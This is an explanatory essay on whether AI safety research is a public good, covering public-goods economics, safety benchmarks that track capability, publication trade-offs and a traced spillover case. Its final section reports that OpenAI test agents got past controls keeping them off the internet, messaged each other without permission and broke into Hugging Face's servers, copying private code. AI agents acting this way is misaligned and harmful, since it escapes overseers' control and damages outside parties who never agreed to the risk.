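# AI safety research as a public good: how to judge the argument and what it asks of whom

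## What the claim says and the economics it rests on

AI safety research studies how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Many researchers, officials and companies call it a public good. Roughly, they mean that people gain from it whether or not they pay, and that markets will therefore produce too little of it. They use the claim to argue for public research funds, for binding rules on developers (the companies and laboratories that build the most capable AI models) and for international bodies to oversee AI.

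Suppose a stranger takes a schoolteacher's photograph from her school's website and asks an image generator to turn it into a sexual picture. The generator refuses because its developer used a method that researchers had worked out some years earlier for training image models to turn down such requests. The teacher, who has never used an AI product, has gained a good deal from research she did not pay for and has never heard of, and she will never find out. She is a bystander, someone whom an AI system can affect although she neither uses it nor deals with its developer.

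The teacher is invented, and real cases like hers are hard to document because an image that was never made leaves no record. The harm itself is familiar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives intimate imagery made without consent as an example of a market failure, because the victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't part of the developer's costs.

### Four kinds of goods

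Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, which is true of bread but not of a mathematical proof. A good is excludable if its supplier can keep people who do not pay from using it. A cinema can turn them away, but a street lamp also lights the street for residents who did not contribute to it. These two properties give four kinds of goods. The examples in the table come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025).

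| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: fish stocks in the ocean |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a satellite network, an academic journal | Public good: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease |

A public good in the strict sense is both non-rival and non-excludable. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces this definition to the economist Richard Musgrave, who first used the two criteria together in 1969 and, with Peggy Musgrave, published the first version of the table classifying goods by them in 1973. Textbooks usually credit Paul Samuelson instead. Few things fit the definition perfectly, and the economist James Buchanan called it "highly restrictive" in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*.

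The teacher's case involves two goods, the training method and the protection it gives her, and the protection can be a public good even if the method is not. The method is knowledge, so ten companies can use it as easily as one, but its inventors could have kept it secret or licensed it for a fee, which would have made it a club good. The protection is a lower chance that anyone will make such a picture of her, and the company had no practical way to limit that to people who paid.

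Some writers use the term more loosely. The research group AI Impacts (2016) described a public good as, roughly, a desirable good that private companies are likely to undersupply. That definition is harmless for many purposes, but it makes the argument that markets undersupply AI safety circular, because calling AI safety a public good already assumes the conclusion. Under the strict definition, undersupply still has to be shown.

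### Externalities and free riding

An externality, or spillover, is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a decision and that no price reflects. According to the textbook chapter *Public Goods*, perhaps a third or a half of the social benefit of new inventions spills over to people other than the inventor, who still earns some return. The chapter presents a public good as the extreme case, where so much of the benefit goes to others that a private firm could not expect to receive any of it. AI safety research probably falls short of that extreme and looks more like an invention with unusually large spillovers, since a developer whose models misbehave can lose customers.

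Harms spill over to outsiders too, as when a company releases an unsafe system without their agreement. This is separate from the benefit that outsiders get from published safety research without paying for it, and either can occur without the other. For example, a factory that poisons one neighbour's well creates an externality but no public good, and the obvious remedy is to make the factory stop or pay.

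Free riding means taking the benefit of a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. Desmarais-Tremblay finds the first clear statement of the problem in English in a long footnote to an article that Musgrave published in 1939. Suppose a large number of people pay voluntarily for a public service they all enjoy. If one of them cuts his contribution, he is better off, because the total hardly changes and he still enjoys the service. Nobody notices, so nobody retaliates. But everyone else can reason the same way, and if they all do, the service shrinks. Earlier writers had set such people aside as a "pathological" group, but Musgrave asked what would happen if everyone behaved like them. Buchanan brought the term "free rider" into public finance in 1964, and Mancur Olson extended the argument to collective action in general the following year.

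*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI, describing developers with an incentive to free-ride on one another's safety investments. But Musgrave assumed purely selfish behaviour only for the sake of argument; in his 1937 dissertation he had called that hypothesis as unrealistic as pure altruism. His argument also requires a large group, so that one missing contribution goes unnoticed. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and each would notice if a rival pulled out of a joint project. His reasoning fits bystanders much better, because there are billions of them.

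### When a safety project is worth its cost

In 1954, Samuelson published the standard rule for how much of a public good to produce. The article was two and a half pages long (Pickhardt, 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*), and Samuelson later described it as a mathematical exposition of a theory that went back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers.

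In words: keep supplying the good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals its marginal cost. "Marginal" means "from one more unit". In symbols, for *n* people,

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where MBᵢ is what one more unit is worth to person *i* and MC is what that unit costs. Suppose that a safety programme is running and someone proposes another month of work. Find out what the month would be worth to each person it affects, add up the answers and compare the total with the cost. If the total is higher, the month is worth funding, and the same question arises about the next one. Later months usually bring less, and the right place to stop is where the total has fallen to the cost.

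A safety result is a public good because it benefits many people at once, so all their benefits count against its cost, whereas only one person eats a given loaf of bread, so only that person's benefit counts. A developer that funds research for its own benefit ignores the benefits to everyone else, so it stops funding it much earlier, at the point where its own marginal benefit equals the cost.

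Many real projects are all or nothing, and for these the rule reduces to comparing total benefit with total cost. In an invented example, an industry has three developers, all of whom could use the results of a research project. Each developer would gain 12 million dollars through fewer failures and less repair work, and bystanders would gain 100 million in total. The table shows what is left after paying for the project if it costs 30 million and if it costs 60 million.

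| Level (amounts in millions of dollars) | Total gain | Net, at a cost of 30 | Net, at a cost of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 12 | −18 | −48 |
| The industry (three developers) | 36 | +6 | −24 |
| Society (developers and bystanders) | 136 | +106 | +76 |

If the work costs 30 million, no developer will pay for it alone, but all three would gain by agreeing to split the cost, since each would put in 10 million and get back 12 million. If it costs 60 million, an agreement no longer helps, because the three together would lose 24 million. They refuse, and society forgoes 136 million in benefits. To prevent this, someone has to take the bystanders' 100 million in benefits into account, for example a government that pays part of the cost. A contribution of slightly more than 24 million would be enough, because the developers would then have less than 36 million to split and would gain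 by agreeing.

If the project cost less than 12 million, any one of the developers would pay for all of it, and the bystanders would get their 100 million for nothing. Olson called a group "privileged" when some member gains enough to provide the good whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states may sometimes be in that position with respect to AI safety. Large spillovers therefore do not produce a shortfall by themselves. Whether there is one depends on how the cost compares with what the people deciding stand to gain. Above 136 million, the project would not be worth funding, even though its results would be just as non-rival and freely available.

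Free riding is clearest when the project costs 20 million. Two developers could pay 10 million each and still gain, while the third would collect 12 million for nothing, so each would like to be the third. A project costing 30 million may be easier to agree on, because that temptation disappears if the project goes ahead only when all three pay. Two developers would gain only 24 million between them, so they would not continue without the third, and a company that held out would get nothing.

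The 100 million is the least reliable number in the example. The developers can at least estimate their own savings, but bystanders like the teacher do not know that they benefit. Asking them would not produce a reliable number either, because they would have a reason to understate the benefit if what they paid depended on their answer, and no reason to answer carefully if it didn't.

### The argument and its moral step

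With these terms in hand, the usual argument goes as follows.

1. **Shared benefits.** People gain from AI safety whether or not they pay for it, and one person's gain does not reduce another's.
2. **Harm to outsiders.** When AI is unsafe, part of the cost falls on people who neither built the system nor chose to use it.
3. **Shortfall.** Left to themselves, private companies supply less safety than Samuelson's condition calls for.
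4. **Obligation.** Someone therefore has an obligation to make up the difference.

The claims about shared benefits, harm and shortfall are economic. They concern who gains, who loses and how companies behave, and evidence could show any of them to be false. (The word "harm" may suggest wrongdoing, but the economic claim requires only a cost.) The claim about obligation is moral and does not follow from the other three, although the word "therefore" suggests that it does. For example, the project that costs 60 million leaves society 76 million ahead whether the developers, the taxpayers or the teacher and her fellow bystanders pay for it. The calculation therefore shows that the project is worth doing, but not which of them should pay.

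Getting from the shortfall to an obligation requires a moral principle, and who should pay depends on the principle. If whoever creates a risk must pay to reduce it, developers should pay. If people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe a fair share of its burdens, the public should pay part. If governments should buy whatever is worth more to their citizens than it costs, taxpayers should pay, including some who gain very little. A reader can therefore accept every economic claim in the argument and still reject a particular demand for money.

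Some arguments for an obligation rely on less of the economics. Someone who thinks that companies must not endanger strangers can argue from harm to outsiders, without showing that safety is non-rival or that nobody can be kept out of its benefits. Musgrave recognised another ground for public spending, which he called merit wants. These are needs so important to the community that it should not leave them to the market, even where free riding is no problem. His examples included school lunches and housing for the poor. Blomquist and colleagues report a related criticism, that talk of market failure reduces the state's role to repairing markets and draws attention away from unequal access. They mention rights as a different starting point.

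Economists' definitions of public goods fit more naturally into a moral argument than they seem to. Desmarais-Tremblay argues that Musgrave intended his writings on public goods to justify the state's role in providing services, in terms that American economists of the mid-twentieth century would find convincing. Musgrave already believed in that role and did not need the free-rider argument to persuade him.

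### Who has made the claim, and about what

People who call something about AI a public good have meant quite different things. An AI Impacts essay from August 2016 applied the term to "friendly AI", meaning a safe superintelligence deployed for the benefit of humanity. By this definition, a perfectly safe superintelligence would not provide the good if one country built it and kept the benefits for itself. The essay therefore treated restraint among governments as a separate problem from the technical work, using the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods.

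The claim reached a wider audience in 2024. In July, a Chinese working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Blomquist and colleagues read it as treating the capacity to govern AI as the shared good. In early September, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) named AI safety itself as the good, because the risks are global. Strictly, that reason concerns harm to outsiders and doesn't settle whether anyone can be kept from using a particular safety method.

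The Venice scientists also asked for international research funds. An archived copy of their statement says the funds should grow to a "significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, but the version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets the target at a third. It would be safest to check the official text before quoting a figure.

Later that month two more documents used the phrase. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, applies it to pooled scientific knowledge about AI, which the body wanted an international panel to collect and assess. *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has a point headed "Fostering AI as a global public good". According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute, 21 researchers and policy experts signed the declaration on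 22 September. The heading refers to AI itself, and the text beneath it is about systems that improve health and education, although Blomquist and colleagues take the declaration to mean scientific knowledge, and much of it does concern scientific cooperation. Developers sell access to such systems by subscription, so the heading is false as a description. It makes more sense as a hope about how the world might share them. Bengio took part in the Venice meeting and co-sponsored the Manhattan Declaration within the same month, so even one person's support for the public-good claim can cover more than one good.

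Blomquist and colleagues, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Beijing-based Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions, compared these documents in March 2025. They proposed separating the core good, such as AI systems that are safe and controllable, from the tools for providing it, such as testing methods and technical standards. They argued that the core good can be non-excludable even where a company or a government keeps a tool to itself. They also worried that calling safety a public good may make it easier for the few developers and states that could do most about it to spread the blame, and that companies may do less research if they expect to have to give away their results.

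Since then, several papers have applied the claim to narrower goods. *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring developers to release small "analog" versions of their models, relies on Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that private actors invest too little in ideas because others can copy them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) focuses on exploratory safety research, which has large spillovers and upfront costs. It concludes that we should "strongly suspect" undersupply, but doesn't measure it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the claim to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing what AI models can do, and treats a benchmark as non-rival and non-excludable only once it serves as a public standard. One can at least find out what a particular benchmark cost, who paid for it and who has used it without paying, which nobody can do for friendly AI.

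## Which parts of safety work pass the tests

AI safety work is too varied to classify as a whole. It includes a published proof, a company's private monitoring software and a month of an engineer's time, which differ in who can use them and whether an owner can exclude others. Whether a grant or a legal duty concerns a public good therefore depends on the particular item it pays for or requires.

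### A sorting procedure

1. Name the item. "Interpretability", the study of what goes on inside a model, is a whole field. A paper describing one method, the software that runs it and the engineer who wrote the software are separate items, and each gets a different answer.
2. Name the people who benefit and what each of them gets. A buyer and a bystander often get different things from the same piece of work.
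3. Ask whether one person's use leaves less for others.
4. Ask whether anyone could keep out people who do not pay. The answer may change over time, since secrets leak and patents expire.
5. Ask whether the item also makes AI models more capable. This has no part in the definition of a public good, but a result that speeds up development can hurt the bystanders it was meant to protect.

| Item | Who benefits | Does use deplete it? | Can an owner keep non-payers out? | Does it add capability? | Kind of good |
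|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Developers able to apply it, and through them bystanders | No | No | Depends on the result | Public |
| Unpublished in-house methods | The developer, its customers, some bystanders | No | Yes, while the secret holds | Often | Club |
| Safety training data | Developers that train on it | No | Yes, until someone releases it | Often | Club, or public after release |
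| Safety of a product for its buyer | The buyer | No | Yes, by charging for the product | Usually | Club |
| Low chance of catastrophe | Everyone | No | No | No, though the means may | Public |
| Expert staff | Whoever employs them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Computing power | Whoever rents or owns it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Private |

Only published research and a low chance of catastrophe are public goods as they stand. In-house methods and training data become public goods if their owners decide to release them. Published research is a public good partly because AI researchers have usually posted free copies of their papers. If they stopped, journals could limit access to readers who pay.

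Companies can limit some benefits of product safety to their subscribers, but not others. A chatbot that rarely invents facts gives subscribers some protection against bad advice, and the company can deny that protection to anyone who doesn't subscribe. The model does not become less reliable as more people sign up, although answering each of them uses computing power. Its reliability is therefore a club good. But if the same chatbot refuses to help a poisoner, the refusal protects people who never subscribed, and the company cannot charge them for it.

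Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, overlook this difference. They call the safety of AI systems a public good because people can benefit from a system's safe operation without paying, and any number of people can benefit. By "safe" they mean that people can steer the system and that it inhibits clear misuse, such as for political violence. They are right about bystanders, but buyers have to pay for a product before they can benefit from its reliability.

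Chan and colleagues also argue that developers have an incentive to free-ride on "safety-enhancing" data, such as people's judgements about which of two answers is less harmful. That incentive exists only if developers expect others to share their data, which gives each a reason to wait. If the data stays private, no one can free-ride on it, and each developer has to collect its own. If a good data set costs 5 million dollars (an invented figure), three developers then spend 15 million when one shared set could have served them all.

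Chan and colleagues propose a public data trust, a body that holds training data on the public's behalf, to deal with both the duplication and the waiting. The trust would pay for safety data and publish it, and outsiders could then check it for faults. Some of the data would be risky to publish, however. They point out that a filter for violent images probably has to learn from violent images, and they want the trust to keep hazardous material separate from its main collection where it can.

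Blomquist and colleagues instead sort the field into three layers. The technical layer contains the safety of AI systems, along with testing tools and safety protocols. They compare this safety to clean air, except that people have to build and maintain it. The knowledge layer contains scientific understanding, which may be a public good in its own right or only a tool for providing safety, as medical knowledge is for health. The institutional layer contains practices such as incident-response protocols, which other organisations can copy without making them less effective.

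Each item still needs its own test, whatever its layer, because the technical layer alone includes both a low chance of catastrophe and a testing tool that a company may keep for itself.

Blomquist and colleagues also suggest that competition between states can compromise the non-rivalry of technical measures. This stretches the term, because if China adopts an American testing method, the method still works as well in America as it did before. America's lead does shrink, and a government that values its lead has a motive for secrecy. Competition therefore affects whether states will exclude one another from using the method, but the method remains non-rival.

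### Rival inputs and non-rival results

Staff and computing power are rival, because an engineer building a containment system cannot work on interpretability at the same time, and a processor can run only so many experiments at once. They are also excludable, since whoever employs or owns them can easily refuse to share them. But the knowledge they produce is non-rival.

*Position*, a paper by staff of the company Martian, estimates that producing and publishing a small "analog" of a leading model costs 92,759 dollars, most of it for about 7,400 hours of processor time. Nobody else can use those hours, but once the developer has released the model, any number of researchers can download it and experiment on it. In two such studies that the paper describes, researchers used less than 80 dollars of processor time to find ways of steering a small model's behaviour and transfer them to larger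 ones.

Rival inputs are likely to weaken the effect of a grant. If the supply of skilled researchers is limited, some of the new money will only raise their pay or move them between employers. Suppose a public institute hires ten researchers from a developer's safety team. The public gains any extra benefit from publishing their work but loses the work they would have done at the company. The hires may still be worthwhile, but they add less than ten researchers' worth of new research. Funding computing power raises a different problem, because the same processors can train more capable models.

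### When AI systems do part of the research

AI systems now do some safety research, and this changes which inputs are scarce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, AI agents devised training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception. The best methods cut the failures significantly and largely preserved the models' general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the researchers had held back and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had developed them on.

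Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method, and the agents' best methods did better than theirs. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. Eight hours is a short time for research, and the researchers had only one attempt, so the comparison probably overstates the agents' advantage. Even so, it suggests that some safety research no longer requires many scarce experts.

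A developer can run as many copies of such an agent as its processors allow, so the limit on research becomes computing power instead of skilled people. Computing power is just as rival, because a processor hour used for safety agents can't be used to train or run a commercial model. The developer also decides who else may use its best agents, so a university might have to buy research labour from the company whose models it wants to examine. An agent that can improve a model's honesty can probably also make it better at programming, so automated researchers do badly on the fifth step of the procedure.

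People still have to judge the results, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents could look convincing yet contain systematic errors that neither the agents nor their supervisors notice. Developers would then believe they had made a system safe when they had not. This could happen even without sabotage by the agents if safety research includes important tasks that lack a clear standard of success and many of those tasks are hard to supervise.

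The Anthropic Fellows study does not resolve this worry, because it covered only failures that public benchmarks can already measure. If the worry is justified, the attention of people who can check difficult research becomes the scarcest input. Checking before publication also matters more, because wrong results are non-rival too, and every developer can copy them.

### Why markets undersupply research

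The argument that easy copying discourages private research goes back to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow interpreted invention broadly as the production of knowledge, so the argument covers a training method as well as a machine. Someone also has to pay a high fixed cost to produce knowledge before anybody can use it.

Suppose a safety method costs 15 million dollars to develop and would bring its inventor 10 million a year in extra business until rivals copy it. If copying takes two years, the inventor earns 20 million and the project is profitable. If it takes six months, the inventor would earn only 5 million and so never starts, even though the method may be worth 100 million to society in both cases. Better protection against copying would solve the inventor's problem, but rivals would then go without a method they could have used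 at almost no extra cost.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that much of safety research fits this description. Economists regularly find larger spillovers from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other kinds, and safety research is mostly intangible. Trout also argues that safety has room for basic research, which has large upfront costs, because its branches are so young. In 2025, he wrote that the study of how to control untrustworthy AI systems was less than a year old and that the study of neural network interpretability was about five years old.

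A young field has many discoveries left to make, but some of them may earn back what they cost. Developers sometimes publish safety methods they could have kept secret, so fear of copying can hardly be what limits their spending on those methods. They may spend little because the method would earn them little even if nobody else had it. In the example, a method that brings in no extra business is not worth 15 million to its inventor, however long it stays secret.

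### What customers pay for

The case against a shortfall starts from the fact that people want products that work. Language models sometimes state invented facts with confidence, an error known as hallucination. Banks hesitate to use such a model in their core business, so a developer that solved the problem would win many customers. Trout accepts this and concludes that fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing the common accidents that cost customers money. Some sellers have also promised to defend their business customers against copyright claims, which gives them a direct financial interest in what their models produce.

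The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a safety method in which people compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Researchers published the method in 2017, so any company could copy it. Developers still spent heavily on refining it because it makes models more helpful as well as less harmful, and it remains central to the training of leading systems.

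If most safety work were like this, public money would do little good, because developers would do the work anyway to please their customers, and bystanders would benefit without paying. Supporters of the public-good argument therefore need to identify safety work that customers do not reward.

Work to reduce the risk of rare catastrophes is the obvious candidate. Customers cannot see that one model is slightly less likely than another to cause a disaster ten years from now, and Trout argues that reducing such a risk brings no reliable competitive advantage. His evidence is only suggestive. He cites press reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and the closure of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems.

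He also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have "more" or "much more" priority. When the question included biased decisions among its examples of safety research, the total stayed the same but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. But the respondents may have cared less about bias, and their view of what deserves priority doesn't measure what companies earn.

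Preventing misuse is another candidate. Someone who wants a sexual picture of the schoolteacher sees the generator's refusal as a defect, so this customer gives the company a financial reason not to protect her. Other customers may prefer a company that refuses such requests, but Chan and colleagues think it plausible that people will keep using a product after learning that it enables misuse, because it is useful. They say the question needs more study.

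A funder can ask whether customers would notice if the developer skipped a particular project, and whether they would leave or pay less. If they would, the developer probably has enough reason to do the work.

### Safety work that advances capability

RLHF also shows how hard it can be to separate safety from capability, because the same training makes a chatbot more polite, more useful and easier to sell. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "safety-capability paradox" for the wider problem that many safety measures either need advanced AI to work or help to produce it. They divide safety work as follows.

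| Separable from capability | Entangled with capability |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful content or discrimination | Alignment research that needs an advanced understanding of AI |
| Protocols and frameworks for testing safety | Evaluation frameworks that need sophisticated AI reasoning |
| Incident response and documentation standards | Reliability improvements that raise performance |
| Tools for auditing and explaining what a model does | Oversight methods that may advance general capability |
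| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | |

Evaluation frameworks appear in both columns, and interpretability is just as hard to place. Blomquist and colleagues recommend it as something developers can credibly separate from capability, but they also use it as their example of work that could enable riskier applications. Research topics are evidently too broad to sort this way, and even sorting a single method would ideally involve some measurement.

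*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt at one. It examines which safety benchmarks merely track how capable a model is. A company can raise its score on such a benchmark by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the test scores. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means a safer model. The correlation ranges from 1, for the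 same order, to −1, for the reverse order.

| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for research on oversight (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers of the kind people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
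| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventures (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. For comparison, capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability.

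Sometimes the choice of formula decided the matter. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. Ren and colleagues found that one measure of calibration, the root mean square error, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96. The reason is that the Brier score adds two things together:

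Brier score = E[(P − C)²] + E[P(1 − P)]

Here C is a model's stated confidence, P is the share of answers given with that confidence that turn out to be right, and E is the average. Only the term containing C measures calibration. A model that is always 50 per cent sure and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90 per cent sure and right nine times in ten. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09, where lower is better, so the more accurate model is wrongly credited with better calibration.

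If a safety score correlates highly with capability, developers will raise it while pursuing capability. Under the public-good argument, this is a reason not to spend public money on it. A low or negative correlation means somebody has to work on the problem deliberately, although customers may still be willing to pay for that work.

The correlations show whether more capable models score better on safety. They reveal much less about whether a particular safety result will make models more capable, which is what bystanders need to know. To find that out, researchers would have to apply the method to a model and measure its capabilities before and after.

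The 2024 models are now well out of date, but later tests of model behavior have mostly found a weak link between safety and capability too. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their standing on a popular ranking of general ability. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on human rights in people's lives, the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 points lower.

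*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) usefully distinguishes two reasons why an agent that operates a phone may avoid doing something dangerous. It may have chosen well, or it may have been unable to work the app. Across eight models, general ability correlated at 0.91 with taking any relevant action at a risky moment, but at only 0.24 with the share of those actions that were safe. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 had almost the same general score but chose safely 88 and 31 per cent of the time, respectively. With only eight models, however, the 0.24 is very uncertain, and the usual formula gives a 95 per cent interval from about −0.56 to 0.81.

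In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show how much such figures can vary. They tested models from 2024 and 2025 on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which are unsafe. A measure that gave equal weight to spotting unsafe and harmless records had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models, but 0.16 across 20. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models on the benchmark's official score.

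Wang and colleagues are independent researchers who call their analysis exploratory, but the arithmetic of the always-unsafe program is easy to check. To decide whether a line of work is separable, a funder should ask which measure the researchers used and how many models they tested, rather than rely on a single correlation.

### When publication stops being a clear benefit

Publishing a safety result can leave bystanders worse off if it leads people to use AI more, or in riskier ways. Suppose 100 companies let AI agents run some hazardous process, and each has a 4 per cent chance per year of an accident that hurts outsiders. A published method then cuts that chance to 3 per cent. If the number of companies stays the same, the expected number of accidents falls from four a year to three. But if the agents are now reliable enough for 150 companies to use them, it rises to 4.5.

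In general, if a method reduces the risk per use by a fraction *r* and increases use by a fraction *g*, expected accidents fall only when

(1 − *r*)(1 + *g*) < 1, or equivalently *g* < *r* / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is a quarter, bystanders gain as long as use grows by less than a third. The formula assumes that accidents do not become more serious, which is doubtful if the method also makes the agents more capable. It also leaves out the gains to the 50 new companies and their customers, so society as a whole may benefit even if the people living near the process do not.

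For a shutdown mechanism or an incident-response protocol, *g* is probably small, and the case for publication is strong. The case is weaker for methods that make AI more dependable at difficult tasks, because a lack of dependability often limits its use. *Position* lists faster AI progress among the benefits of releasing small models for safety research. Readers who want faster progress will see that as a reason to release them, but by the reasoning above it could harm bystanders.

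The decision to publish a method matters much more when other researchers would have taken years to find it. If they would have found it within a few months, publication only brings its good and bad effects forward. Publishing a description of a new jailbreak helps attackers as well as the developers who want to block it, and the attackers may act first.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest passing sensitive results through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing the principle of a method while withholding the details. This would turn a public good into a club good. It could keep dangerous details from attackers, but developers outside the club would lack the method, and bystanders would still be exposed to their systems.

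## Harm to people and organisations that do not use the system

When an AI system goes wrong, the loss may fall on a stranger, a supplier, a rival or the developer itself. Only some of these losses support the case for public money or binding rules. Anyone who relies on that case has to trace each loss from the decision that caused it to the person or organisation that bore it.

### How to trace a spillover

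1. Find the decision that led to the harm and the person or company that made it. It should be something they could have done differently, such as starting a test or releasing a model. There may be several such decisions.
2. List the people and organisations that lost something.
3. Ask whether each of them had dealings with the developer. A customer can ask for a lower price or better terms in return for taking a risk, but a bystander usually learns of the risk after the damage.
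4. Estimate what each of them lost, compared with what would have happened without the decision.
5. Find out who paid. If a developer compensates everyone in full, and knew beforehand that it would have to, it had as much reason to prevent the harm as the victims did.

Losses that come only from a change in prices do not count. Suppose 1,000 firms each pay 1,000 dollars a year for an AI translation service, and a new competitor forces the seller to cut its price to 800 dollars. The seller loses 200,000 dollars a year, but its customers save the same amount, so society as a whole loses nothing. Economists call this kind of effect a pecuniary externality.

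Now suppose that an AI accident forces the same seller to spend 200,000 dollars on rebuilding its servers. This is a real loss rather than another transfer, even though the engineers who do the work get the money, because they could have spent that time building something useful. If a stranger's decision caused the loss, it is an externality of the kind the public-good argument depends on.

### Accidents that reach other people's systems

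In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The test measured how well models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and some agents looked for the answers elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had fewer safeguards than the company's public products and got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and about 700 joined the attack.

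OpenAI could have decided differently at several points. According to its technical report, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July and made it public the next day.

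Other people's choices contributed too. Some Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed on the internet, and Hugging Face's own software had flaws that the agents used. But OpenAI was the only party that knew about the test and could have stopped it, so the trace should start with OpenAI.

Forlini (2026) reported in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that OpenAI had found four other services its agents had entered. The table combines the losses at Hugging Face with the two outside accounts that OpenAI describes most fully. The figure of five data sets comes from Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and much of the rest comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

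| Party | Dealings with OpenAI | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI was a customer | Agents ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied four private collections of code. Staff rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside investigators. |
| Owners of five data sets | Unclear | Agents gained access to their data, which seems to have been related to the test. |
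| Other Hugging Face users | Some may be customers | Hugging Face advised them to replace their access tokens and check their accounts. |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company | Unclear | Agents took over its application and used it in the attack. |
| A user of a storage service that OpenAI does not name | Unclear | Agents kept files in the user's account. |

OpenAI was already a customer of Hugging Face, so Hugging Face was not a complete bystander. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. But Hugging Face did not know about the test, so it could not have refused to take part or charged for the risk.

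The loss to users is easy to overlook because each of them lost so little that nobody would sue over it. If 100,000 users (an invented number) each spent six minutes replacing a token, they lost 10,000 hours in total, or about five years of one person's work.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for 100 million dollars' worth of computing power and a full record of what the agents had done. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, OpenAI had publicly committed to neither by late July, and Hugging Face had not sued. Delangue wanted the computing power for the Hugging Face community to build defences, so the 100 million is not an estimate of the company's losses. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI earns a 70 per cent margin on computing. If that is right, and the 100 million is measured at OpenAI's selling prices, the computing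 power would cost OpenAI about 30 million to supply.

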